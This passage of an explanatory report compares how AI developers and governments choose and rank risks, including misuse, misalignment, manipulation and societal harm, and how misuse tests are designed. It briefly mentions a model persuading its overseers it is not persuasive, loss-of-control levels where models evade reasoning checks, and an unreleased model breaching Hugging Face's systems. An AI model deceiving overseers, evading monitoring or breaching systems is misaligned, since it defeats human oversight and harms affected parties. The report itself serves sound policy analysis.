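Deliberate harms can also fail the criteria. *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (Maynard, 2026) traces one example, OpenAI's treatment of persuasion. The first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, covered cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, model autonomy and persuasion. It defined persuasion as using a model to convince people to change their beliefs, and rated it on the same four-step scale as the other categories, from low to critical. OpenAI set the critical level at content that could get almost anyone to act against their natural interest.

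In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion altogether, without even moving it to the research tier. It gave three reasons:

- The framework now covered only harms that meet a specific definition of severity, and persuasion didn't fit the criteria.
- Many of the problems need solutions at the level of society. OpenAI cited its work with a body that develops standards for tracing the origin of media, and its support for state laws on the subject in Florida and California.
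- Other company policies already covered the risk. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), these include the Model Spec (its published rules for how models should behave), limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as covert influence operations.

OpenAI didn't say which of the five criteria persuasion failed. Its reference to severity suggests that the problem was counting the harm in deaths or dollars, which is hard to do for a manipulated election. The only technical explanation that the blogger thezvi could find was the test for instantaneous or irremediable harm. The blogger agreed that a harm people can fix after it starts doesn't need such heavy precautions, but argued that persuasion could stop people from fixing it. People who have come to believe something false may not want anyone to correct it, and a very persuasive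 model could convince its overseers that it wasn't very persuasive.

On this view, society would also respond too late to a model at the old critical level. The objection concerns an ability that OpenAI had not reported in any model, so it doesn't show that persuasion was already a severe risk in 2025. It is still a good reason to track the ability, because a developer that waits for severe harm before it starts measuring loses the benefit of a preparedness policy.

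Another weakness of the argument about society is that it would also apply to biological risk, which OpenAI tracks. OpenAI doesn't control the laboratories and materials that a biological attack depends on, just as it doesn't control the accounts, audiences and platforms that an influence campaign depends on. The need for help from others is a reason to do more than test the model, but it isn't by itself a reason to stop testing.

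OpenAI brought persuasion back in May 2026 under the name "harmful manipulation", in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. It wrote this document, which sits alongside the Preparedness Framework, to meet new laws in California and the European Union. The new category covers influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. Maynard sees little evidence that the risk had suddenly grown in the intervening year. In his account, regulators were now helping to decide which risks were listed, and that was the change.

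Manipulation returned to the list without the test programme it had in 2023. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and sets no graded levels for manipulation, although it sets three for each of the other categories. It estimates severity and probability for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but is still developing a way to assess manipulation. It also believes that monitoring after release will often work better than testing beforehand. That may be right for influence operations, which appear as patterns across many accounts, but monitoring would be less useful for learning in advance whether a new model is far more persuasive than the last.

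### What seven companies include

The table compares seven companies' policies as of December 2026. It draws on the companies' own documents, METR's comparison and the grading in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). Several companies have revised their policies since the comparison and grading, so the first column gives the version each row describes.

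| Company and policy | Misuse | Misalignment or loss of control | Mistakes | Societal harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (version 2.2; version 3 replaced it in February 2026) | Yes | Yes, through a required argument about misaligned goals | No | No |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (version 2, with a rewrite announced in August 2026) | Yes | Partly, through safeguards and Research Categories | No | No |
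| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Yes | Yes, loss of control | Only "accidents" with weapons materials | Manipulation, exploratory |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (version 3.1, April 2026) | Yes | Yes, with its own thresholds | No | Manipulation |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (2025 version) | Yes: cyber, chemical, biological | No | No | No |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework (2025 version) | Yes | Not a named category | No | No |
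| Amazon, Frontier Model Safety Framework (2025 version) | Yes | Not a named category | No | No |
| xAI, risk management framework (August 2025 version) | Yes, as malicious use | Yes, as loss of control | No | No |

The rows for Anthropic, Meta and xAI need the most care. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a non-profit's graded comparison of AI companies, found that all three had published or updated fuller frameworks, as had OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Drafters borrowing wording from any of the five should start from the newest text.

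Anthropic's policy has moved somewhat away from its 2023 division into misuse and autonomy. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a side-by-side comparison, quotes a requirement for an "affirmative case" about misaligned goals. Anthropic would have to identify the most immediate risks from models that pursue such goals and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. The developer must therefore argue that the model is safe, whereas a capability threshold relies on testers to find a danger. Like OpenAI, Anthropic has a second document, a Frontier Compliance Framework published in December 2025, which Stelling and colleagues considered less comprehensive than version 2.2 of the main policy.

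OpenAI's second document has a much lower severity threshold than its first, and includes the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The winter blackout would easily exceed that threshold, but the slow run of wrong doses would count only if a single incident reached it. OpenAI also defines the weapons category to include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear "accidents" as well as attacks. This is a rare provision that could cover unintended harm, although the graded levels for weapons still concern how much a model helps people develop them.

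In the same document, loss of control includes autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. But the levels again describe abilities. At the middle level, for example, a model can evade a range of detection methods, including checks on its written reasoning. OpenAI calls these levels exploratory, except for the parts on self-improvement.

xAI states its scope most plainly, dividing the subject into malicious use and loss of control. That is close to a division between intentional and accidental harm, except that the accidental half has no place for a model that is fully under control and simply wrong. A clear scope also doesn't guarantee firm commitments. xAI relies heavily on quantitative benchmarks, according to METR, but Stelling and colleagues note that the final version dropped specific capability thresholds that had been in the draft.

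A company marked "not a named category" may still address models that act on their own. Microsoft and Amazon belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which reports that every member covers at least two of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour. Google DeepMind covers the widest range. Stelling and colleagues found that it was the only company to cover all four of weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and automated AI research. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains, extending the thresholds it had refined in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025).

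The harms covered by OpenAI's Preparedness Framework may change soon. In August 2026, the company said it was rewriting the framework as its models neared or crossed thresholds, many of which dated from 2023 (*OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, The Free Press Journal). The announcement followed an incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring requires about 20% more computing.

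OpenAI's later statements cover accidental harm more fully, mostly as misalignment. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Its guidelines include investigations of misalignment incidents. In OpenAI's November post, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the section on public release covers misuse and misalignment. Mistakes appear elsewhere in the post, as something that monitors should detect in a model's reasoning and actions. Monitoring for mistakes is sensible, but it catches them only as they happen and doesn't set a level of risk at which the company would hold a model back.

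### The grades for identifying risks

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI graded twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each criterion, a framework could score from 0%, if the company didn't mention the matter, to 100%, for the highest possible standard.

Risk identification made up a quarter of the total score. The graders checked how well a company covers known risks and justifies what it leaves out, whether it has a process for finding unknown risks, and whether it works out how each risk could lead to harm. OpenAI scored highest with 32%, followed by Anthropic with 26%, Meta with 23%, and Google DeepMind and xAI with 22% each. Amazon scored 11% and Microsoft 7%. The median for all twelve companies was 16%, and a company that copied the best existing practice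 on every criterion would have scored 47%.

Stelling and colleagues found that most companies don't explain their choice of risks. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for justifying exclusions. OpenAI and Meta publish their criteria for inclusion but don't show how the excluded categories fail to meet them. OpenAI's short explanation for dropping persuasion fits this finding. Cohere did give a reason for rejecting nuclear, radiological and autonomy risks, saying that studies of them use immature methods, which is equivalent to the "measurable" criterion.

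All twelve companies scored lowest on unknown risks, between 0% and 10%, because none commits to a process for discovering categories of harm it hasn't already listed. Amazon and G42 only suggest that red teaming might reveal new risks. None of the twelve commits to using red-team findings to improve its scenarios for how harm could happen, and none publishes scores for how likely or severe those scenarios are.

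This gap probably matters more for accidents than for misuse, because a drafter can list the weapons an attacker would want, but the next accident may come from a combination of circumstances nobody has thought of. OpenAI's 2023 framework listed "unknown unknowns" as a concern in its own right. As thezvi observed, the 2025 version instead relies on revising the framework once a new danger is known, which is too late for the first accident of its kind.

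The grades measure written promises, so a company with good practices and a vague document scores badly. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a framework describes a process, but not whether the process would work. This helps explain why Meta finished just ahead of Google DeepMind overall, while other rankings that count research and published test results put Google DeepMind well ahead. SaferAI had also helped G42 write its framework, which came third overall, as the paper discloses. The percentages are therefore less informative than the gaps that all twelve companies share.

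Frameworks have become more complete but are still vague. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute judged that the updated frameworks had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who decides. But it credited Anthropic with solid tests for scheming and other misalignment, so a company's tests can go further than its policy requires.

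### Risks without an owner

Maynard gives persuasion as an example of an "orphan risk", a danger that matters to society but that the company's public commitments assign to no one. He compared the safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026, and identified four filters that determine which risks a company includes when it writes its own list: measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost. Two of the four appear openly in OpenAI's criteria. No company lists competitive cost as a criterion, so Maynard infers that filter from what companies include and leave out.

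Maynard uses the term "safety differential" for the gap between the risks that companies select for themselves and those that regulators select for them. OpenAI does not select manipulation, for example. The EU's code of practice treats it as one of four risks that a developer must always consider, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025). Maynard attributes the exclusion to how these companies define risk. He proposes defining risk more widely, as a threat to value, which would include harms that cause no deaths.

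Developers say that other policies cover the harms their frameworks leave out. OpenAI said this about persuasion, and it notes in the Preparedness Framework that its wider safety work addresses many harms below the severity threshold. It sets the threshold high so that the gravest risks get proportionate attention. This reasoning has some merit, since a framework that treated every wrong answer as seriously as a biological weapon would be unworkable.

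Maynard accepts that OpenAI's other responses to persuasion are real but objects that they are discretionary. Outside the framework, the company has published no threshold for persuasion, hasn't committed in advance to any response, and keeps no public version history that would let outsiders see a promise weaken. The evidence supports this narrower complaint better than it supports the idea that nobody is responsible, because policy documents can't show how many people inside a company work on a risk. The paper is also a preprint that Maynard rewrote from a draft by Fable 5, a model made by Anthropic, one of the four companies he compares.

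Mistakes fit Maynard's description in much the same way. Even if a developer has a large reliability team, outsiders can't tell how many errors would stop a release unless the framework sets a threshold. A drafter can reduce this problem with little effort by listing each harm the framework excludes, the criterion it fails, the policy that covers it, and the person responsible for it.

In February 2024, *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* (Katzke, 2024) suggested that Anthropic had designed its policy with only misuse and autonomous replication in mind, leaving out accidental and structural risks. An Anthropic employee, giving his own opinions, replied online that "we've been thinking about all four". He said that Anthropic could not solve structural risks alone but took them into account. For example, it left other developers' models out of its baseline, so a rival's dangerous release would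 not make the same danger acceptable in an Anthropic model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* supported the early Anthropic and OpenAI frameworks overall but found that they addressed structural risks poorly.

On accidents, the employee saw a continuous range from deliberate scheming by a model to a system confused by unfamiliar conditions. He acknowledged that the policy gave accidents less emphasis, because they depend more on how and where someone deploys a model. He invited Katzke to suggest any good way to evaluate accident risks before deployment. Katzke had none, but said he might propose the problem to his team.

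## Ranking security, safety and societal risks

After choosing which harms a framework covers, its drafters have to rank them, because no developer can test equally hard for everything. The ranking depends mainly on whether they give more weight to likelihood or severity. Harms that already happen in ordinary use, many of them unintended, rank higher if likelihood counts for more, while rare disasters, which current frameworks mostly attribute to attackers, rank higher if severity does. There are good arguments for both orders, but they are hard to compare because companies and governments use "security", "safety" and "societal" differently.

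### Two meanings of security

"Security" can mean protecting the model or protecting the public from people who misuse it, and the two need different tests. Testers check how well a company protects its model by trying to break into the servers that hold it or to hijack it with planted instructions. They use uplift studies and safeguard tests to check how well the company protects the public.

Someone with stolen weights can retrain the model until it stops refusing harmful requests, so a break-in can undo every safeguard meant for the public. Even if nobody can steal the weights, the model may still help customers write malware.

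Frameworks usually treat security and safety separately. METR lists information security measures apart from deployment safeguards. Similarly, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework includes "safety mitigations" in its part on cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control, and covers "security risk management" in another part. Under these headings, a filter that keeps attack code from a criminal is a safety measure. The British government would call it a security measure, so a reader who compares policies only by their headings may see a disagreement that doesn't exist.

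"Societal" describes how widely a harm spreads, so a societal risk can have any cause. Cohere's framework gives two examples of societal harm: a model that consistently fails for particular demographic groups, and a large-scale privacy violation that results from insecure code or malware. The first is probably accidental, while malware is written by someone who intends harm. Ranking security, safety and societal risks as three separate groups will therefore count some harms twice. Recording each harm's cause and spread in separate columns is clearer.

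### Cohere's four harms

Cohere (2025) announced its Secure AI Frontier Model Framework on 11 February 2025, as part of the commitments it made around the Seoul summit. Its customers work in fields such as finance, healthcare and the public sector, and some run its models on their own servers. Cohere ranks risks by what matters most to these customers. It calls a model safe if its outputs do no harm, and secure if nobody can breach the system or its data.

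Cohere divides the risks that come from a model's abilities into malicious use and harmful outputs in ordinary use. It then asks how likely and how severe each harm would be in a particular business setting, and gives four examples:

| Harm | Business setting | Cause | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory outcome | Summarising résumés for managers who make hiring decisions | Unintentional | High | High |
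| Insecure code | Writing code for developers who manage a company's private data | Unintentional | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Child sexual abuse material | Asking a writing assistant for abusive stories | Malicious | Low | Very high |
| Malware | Asking a model for code that could spread malware | Malicious | Low | High to very high |

Discrimination in hiring is the only harm in the table that Cohere rates high for both likelihood and severity. One unfair summary can keep an applicant from getting a job, and the same fault repeated across many applicants can hold back a whole group. Cohere rates malware as unlikely because businesses typically control what employees may do with internal tools, but an attack could cause widespread financial loss and identity theft.

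Sorting the same table by severity reverses the order. The two malicious harms move to the top, and discrimination and insecure code fall to the bottom. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would exclude a biased résumé summary, because its threshold is thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That threshold would probably also exclude abusive stories, which Cohere rates as the most severe of the four. Cohere's severity rating gives weight to how badly a harm affects each victim, while OpenAI's threshold depends on the total harm, so two companies can both claim to put severity first and still disagree about which harms are severe.

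Cohere describes its ratings as illustrative and says that a consumer chatbot would have a different risk profile. Its reasons for the likelihood ratings are fairly weak. It rates discrimination as highly likely because researchers have studied it extensively, but the amount of research on a harm doesn't measure how often it happens. The low ratings for malicious harms depend on controls that Cohere's customers operate. When a customer runs a model privately, Cohere has no access to the data or the computing environment, so it can't see whether those controls work. An employee with a grudge, or an outsider with a stolen password, would already have got past many of them.

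Cohere's *Usage Policy* for customers classifies automated decisions about employment as "High Risk Activities" but exempts back-office work such as document summarisation. The exemption appears to cover a tool that summarises résumés for a human manager, even though Cohere rates this same example high for both likelihood and severity.

### What Cohere tests, and what it doesn't

Cohere's tests largely follow its ranking. It checks new models for bias with the public benchmark BOLD, and it tries to reduce over-refusal, where a model refuses a harmless request. It treats over-refusal as a possible form of discrimination, for example if a model more often refuses to summarise résumés that aren't in English. In one red-teaming exercise, testers changed the wording of safety instructions to see whether the model still followed them. Cohere turned the results into a test for later versions. Before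 major releases, outside testers try to break into the software containers that hold its models.

Cohere considers a model ready for launch when tests show no significant regressions from the versions it has already released. It calls this its "bright line". The rule is easy to apply and suits everyday harms, since a bank that relies on one version needs the next to be at least as reliable. But it sets no absolute standard, so a new model that discriminates against some applicants as much as the last one did would pass. Small declines could also add up over several releases if none is significant on its own.

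The rule is even weaker for malicious use. If a new model refused malware requests as often as the old one but wrote much better code, a comparison of refusal rates would show no regression, even though the malware it did write would do more damage. A capability threshold is meant to catch that kind of change.

Cohere doesn't use such thresholds because it focuses on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today", and it argues that studies of catastrophic abilities are often immature. For instance, it says that existing research on biological risk looks at access to information but leaves out the other steps an attacker would need to take, and doesn't systematically compare language models with the internet. These criticisms of the evidence were fair in early 2025, but they are at least as good a reason to improve the studies as to rank the risks lower.

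Cohere doesn't seem to have changed its position since. In December 2026 its announcement still described version 1.0 as the first published version. In December 2025, METR's list of company frameworks, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, showed no update to Cohere's. That month Cohere published *Building trust in AI* (2025), a post about its governance policies in general. Its legal page now lists an "AI Governance Approach" next to the framework. In The Star's *Canada's Cohere embraces 'low drama' amid AI giant tumult* (2026), Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, contrasts the company's understated approach with that of OpenAI and Anthropic.

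### Expected loss and the worst case

A simple calculation shows why reasonable people rank these harms differently. The figures are invented. Suppose insecure code from a model causes 1,000 losses a year of $10,000 each. Suppose the same model also creates a 0.1% chance each year that an attacker causes a single loss of $10 billion. The average yearly costs are:

- Insecure code: 1,000 × $10,000 = $10 million
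- Attack: 0.001 × $10 billion = $10 million

The two risks have the same expected loss, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. But only the attack meets a catastrophe criterion such as the one in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which includes damage of $1 billion in a single incident. No number of small losses would meet it. Even the $10 billion attack would fall short of the Preparedness Framework's higher threshold.

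The main argument for ranking the attack first is that average losses don't show how much each risk varies from year to year. If the small losses are independent, their total will stay within about $650,000 of $10 million in most years, so businesses can budget for them or insure against them. The attack costs nothing in almost every year and $10 billion in the year it happens, which could bankrupt the developer and leave victims without compensation. If the harm is deaths rather than financial losses, no later payment can make up for it.

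The main argument against ranking the attack first is that a company can learn very little about it from experience, whereas a company that sees a thousand small losses a year can soon tell whether a fix has worked. If the yearly chance of an attack is 0.1%, there is a 99% chance that ten years will pass without one. If the true chance were 1%, ten quiet years would still be about 90% likely. A company with a clean record can therefore barely tell whether its expected loss is $10 million a year or $100 million. Anyone who ranks the attack first is relying on a threat model and expert judgement, which could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. But the estimate could be too low as well as too high, so uncertainty alone doesn't justify moving the attack down the list.

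The small losses may also be less independent than the calculation assumes. If hundreds of employers use one model to summarise résumés, an applicant it treats unfairly at one company will probably be treated the same way at the next. A thousand lost opportunities are worse when concentrated in one group than when spread randomly across a population, but an expected-loss figure doesn't show the difference.

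Customers notice insecure code and complain about it, so a developer has a commercial reason to fix it without a special policy. A $10 billion loss would fall largely on third parties and could exceed what the developer can pay, so the market gives the developer too little reason to prevent one. This supports putting catastrophes first in frontier frameworks in particular. The same reasoning supports ranking discrimination higher than most frameworks do, because a rejected job applicant is not the developer's customer either and may never learn that a model was involved.

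Drafters should estimate how much harm each test would prevent, as well as how much harm there is, because even a perfect ranking of harms wouldn't settle how to spend a testing budget. Suppose, again with invented figures, that $1 million of testing would either prevent a fifth of the small losses from insecure code or halve the chance of the attack. The first option would save $2 million a year and the second an expected $5 million, although the two risks have the same expected cost. If no available test could make the attack less likely, testing for insecure code would be the better use of the money.

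### The UK institute's new name

The UK government prioritised risks by severity when it renamed its AI Safety Institute, a state body that tests advanced models, the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. In *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It also said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

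Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, explained his reasons ten days later in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee. Kyle (2025) wrote that the change matched what the public expects of such a body, and that AI abilities relevant to national security had clearly increased over the previous 18 months. His department would keep the work on bias, partly through the Fairness Innovation Challenge. This division of labour is sensible because universities and regulators can study bias, but few organisations outside government can work with defence scientists to assess whether a model would help someone build a weapon.

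In this case, "security" still covered accidental harm. Kyle ended his letter by warning that risks may come from the models themselves as well as from malicious users, and that the country should not ignore them. The institute therefore kept misalignment within its remit and dropped some societal risks.

A critic quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* supported fast action on crime but feared that the government would leave unaddressed a whole range of harms to people and society that it had earlier promised to tackle through the institute. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* objected to the AI Security Institute's partnership with a defence laboratory. It argued that frontier models have cyber vulnerabilities, so using them in national security work could make a country less secure. This objection is about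 protecting the models, while the government was talking mainly about protecting against people who misuse them.

The documented changes all add to the institute's work. It gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the interior ministry, whose work includes finding ways to stop abusers from making sexual images of children with AI. Kyle also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models, open or closed, wherever they come from. Neither he nor the announcement named any test the institute would drop. In the announcement, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. If they were right, the new name mostly described priorities the institute already had. The critic's complaint could still be right, because the earlier promise on wider harms may never have led to much testing.

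The AI Security Institute, now part of the Cabinet Office, describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. That mission is broad enough to include bias, so the limits on the institute's work come from ministers' statements.

### "Demonstrable risks" in the United States

On 3 June 2025 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) said the centre's evaluations would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". CAISI would also help improve the security of AI systems, compare American systems with those of adversaries, and check adversaries' systems for backdoors and other covert behaviour.

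A backdoor adds a third meaning of security, which is protecting the user from the developer. Shah and colleagues' definition of misuse doesn't cover this, so a drafter whose company builds on another developer's model might want a separate entry for backdoors.

The Commerce Department's term "demonstrable" is similar to Cohere's preference for known or measurable risks, but their lists differ. Cohere cited the weak evidence on biological risk as a reason to concentrate on other harms, while the Commerce Department gave biosecurity as an example of a demonstrable risk. Requiring evidence therefore doesn't settle a ranking unless the drafter also says what kind of evidence is enough. Records of past harm would favour Cohere's order, and test results showing a dangerous ability would favour the Commerce Department's.

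Lutnick's argument was mostly about innovation. He said that censorship and regulation had for too long been "used under the guise of national security" and would no longer limit innovators. A short list of security risks fits that aim. CAISI relies on voluntary agreements with companies, and a short list gives them less reason to fear that testing will lead to broader controls. The drawback is that the Commerce Department named neither discrimination nor loss of control among its examples, although it introduced them with "such as", so the list could still include both.

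Outside observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness. A supportive statement in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* welcomed the continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". Both were judging stated aims. The announcement set out plans but didn't identify any test the centre had started or stopped, so it can't show which reading was more accurate.

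### China's framework

Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, and China's main framework covers the two together. TC260, a national standards committee on cybersecurity, published the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* in September 2024. According to *AI Safety Governance Framework*, a summary by the consultancy Asia Growth Partners, the framework counted bias and poor interpretability as intrinsic risks of AI, alongside tampering and adversarial attacks.

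The committee has revised the framework every year. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains that the 2025 version refined the classification of risks and added principles for grading them. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control, alongside the Communist Party's long-standing focus on "information content". Version 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026. According to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), it divides risks into endogenous, application and derivative ones, and includes a dedicated framework for managing the risks of AI agents. These three terms seem to mean faults in the technology itself, dangers from how people use it, and knock-on effects on society.

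These categories group risks by where they arise and don't by themselves rank them by importance. This is useful to a government, which remains responsible for bias even when a company leaves it to another policy or to somebody else. Knowing where a risk starts also helps to decide whether the developer or the user must act. But a tester with a limited budget still needs to know where to begin, and version 2.0 presumably introduced grading partly for that reason. The World Internet Conference doesn't mention any test that developers added or dropped because of version 3.0.

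Governments differ most over how to rank information risks. British ministers told their institute not to focus on freedom of speech, and Lutnick attacked censorship, while controlling information has been a constant priority in China. The disagreement is about government power as well as the severity of the harm. False content can do damage, but a government that tests models for it has to decide what counts as false or harmful, and may use that power against its critics. A drafter who ranks information risks highly should define the harm narrowly, for example as impersonation or election fraud.

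### The World Internet Conference's order

The World Internet Conference's report, published in November 2026, gives a more explicit ranking. Its AI safety programme has co-leaders from Beijing and the University of Cambridge, and its contributors include Alibaba, Huawei and SaferAI. The report doesn't represent any country's position, and it excludes military uses. It sorts risks into five areas by their effects, and treats the first three as the most pressing:

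1. Misuse and crime, such as fraud and cyberattacks
2. Information integrity, such as deepfakes and false content
3. Critical systems, such as failures in hospitals, finance or energy supply
4. Social cognition and structural risks, such as lost jobs or weaker learning
5. Catastrophic and existential risks, such as loss of control

The case for this order is that the first three areas already cause substantial harm. The World Internet Conference cites an OECD monitor that recorded about 2,700 AI incidents and hazards in the media in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025, and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. The monitor automatically sorts news reports, so its counts partly measure what journalists cover, and the report warns that they don't show how fast incidents are growing.

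The areas describe effects, so each can include both intentional and accidental causes. Critical systems can fail through errors, breakdowns or attacks, and false information may come from a propagandist or a model's factual error. Such a ranking helps people decide what to protect, but a tester also has to specify the cause before choosing a method.

Catastrophe comes last on the list, but it is not ignored. The World Internet Conference judges that real-world exposure to such risks has been limited and that most of the evidence comes from capability tests and experts. In April 2026, for example, an international group of experts warned that AI was reducing the expertise needed for biological misuse. This warning is newer than the research that Cohere criticised, but an expert consensus still doesn't measure how much a model helps an attacker.

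The report also separates the order of concern from the choice of response. It rates each situation on urgency, which depends on how often harm occurs, how fast it spreads and how little time there is to intervene. It also rates the potential consequences, which depend on how far the harm reaches, how long it lasts and whether anyone can reverse it. The ratings are qualitative, with no numerical thresholds, and lead to four responses:

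- Urgent but local harm calls for a rapid response. If criminals clone voices to commit fraud, platforms can share warnings and help victims.
- Widespread harm that builds slowly calls for long-term monitoring.
- Urgent harm that is widespread and hard to reverse calls for tests of dangerous abilities before release, and for a way to shut the system down afterwards.
- Local harm that is neither urgent nor hard to correct calls for routine quality checks.

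Police and platforms can put fraud first while the people who test a model before release put a rarer disaster first, which removes part of the conflict between ranking risks by likelihood and ranking them by severity. Much of the voice-cloning problem depends on how criminals choose their victims, which a laboratory test can't reveal. Testers need to assess the risk of biological weapons before release, because waiting for incidents would be far too late.

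Slow social harm is the hardest to fit into a testing programme. The World Internet Conference cites an experiment with nearly 1,000 secondary-school students. Those who used an AI tutor that could give them answers directly did better in practice, but after losing access they scored about 17% lower in exams than students who had never used one. Testing only the quality of the tutor's answers would have missed this. The evidence on jobs is less clear. The Bank of Korea found that employment among people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026, and that industries with high exposure to AI accounted for 268,000 of those jobs, but it could not separate the effect of AI from other changes in hiring.

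The report is advisory and doesn't document any test that changed because of its ranking. Its assessment of how well 24 countries had prepared for frontier AI risks shows why such a change might be difficult. It found the countries weaker in technical evaluation than in setting up institutions, and fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Without records of these events, a government that wants to put the most frequent harms first has to estimate their frequency largely from the news.

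## Testing for deliberate misuse

Developers rank deliberate attacks among the most severe harms, and the most developed tests in their frameworks are for misuse. The tester chooses an attacker and a skill level, maps the path from the attacker's plan to the harm, and finds the step where the attacker is likely to get stuck. The tester then checks whether the model gets the attacker past that step and, if it does, whether the developer's safeguards block the help. Each choice reduces the number of tests, which keeps the work manageable, but a wrong assumption early on can leave a real danger untested.

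### From an attacker to a test

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) applies this procedure to cyberattacks. The Forum recommends that developers start from the worst plausible outcomes and learn from past cases such as the Morris worm of 1988 and the NotPetya attack of 2017. The developer then writes a scenario that states who the attacker is, which weaknesses they exploit, what happens at each stage of the attack (the "kill chain") and how much damage follows.

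A criminal who wants to lock a hospital's patient records and demand a ransom has to choose a hospital, get into its network, reach the records, lock them and collect the money. Someone without technical training can choose a hospital and write a ransom note, but will probably fail to get into the network. The tester would therefore check whether an untrained person can get in with the model's help. A model that only improved the ransom note would add little danger.

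If the developer had started with three types of attacker, five stages and four types of target, it would have had 60 combinations to test. Choosing the untrained criminal as the attacker leaves 20, and choosing the break-in as the stage leaves four. But if criminals can already buy access to hospital networks from specialists, and the hard part is reaching the records, all four tests could give reassuring results even though the model solves that harder problem.

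Developers can use workshops and staged exercises to find the real obstacle to misuse. The Frontier Model Forum recommends checking threat models against data from companies that respond to break-ins. It also recommends updating threat models regularly, because criminals keep finding new uses for AI tools. A developer can then link each scenario to particular tests, so that a score relates to a specific danger. The Forum acknowledges that nobody has settled how test performance translates into risk.

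### Novices, experts and states

The Forum found that most of its members' cyberattack thresholds cover either models that greatly help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks or models that can carry out an entire attack by themselves. Amazon's threshold assumes a moderately skilled attacker, such as someone with an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive cyber operations, and Microsoft's High level assumes low to medium skill. To apply these thresholds, testers need evidence of what such people can do with the model. Meta instead describes outcomes, such as the automated compromise of a well-protected corporate network, so its testers can run a model on a practice network without a human attacker.

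The table sketches how the assumed attacker changes the tests.

| Assumed attacker | What holds the attacker back | Tests this adds | Tests that matter less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Basic knowledge, practical skill, troubleshooting | Uplift studies with untrained people; safeguard tests using publicly known techniques | Tests of help that only an expert could use |
| Expert criminal | Time, labour, a shortage of undiscovered flaws | Tests of finding new vulnerabilities; measurements of time saved | Tests of textbook knowledge |
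| State | Very strong defences, the number of operations it can run at once | Tests of fully automated attacks on well-defended targets; tests of whether a spy could steal the weights | Refusal tests, because a state with stolen weights can train the refusals away |

A developer that assumes misusers are novices, and finds that its model doesn't help them, still doesn't know whether the model helps experts. An expert can spot a wrong answer, discard it and use the rest, whereas a novice may follow it and fail. Finding that the model does help novices is more informative, since such a model could presumably help anyone.

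Most frameworks have no threshold for highly skilled, well-resourced groups such as state hackers, even though the Frontier Model Forum notes that they could do the most harm. Microsoft is a partial exception, because its Critical level includes help for a "well-resourced and expert actor". The Forum suggests that such groups may get less immediate value from the models and pay more attention to international norms. The point about value is reasonable when a model provides knowledge, which a state already has, but weaker when it automates work, because a state with 50 good hackers would gain a great deal from a model that does the work of 5,000.

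The harm from uplift also depends on how many people attempt an attack. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. No affordable trial would detect the change, but if 10,000 novices tried, about ten more would succeed. The Forum lists this kind of cumulative uplift as an open question.

### A trial with 153 novices

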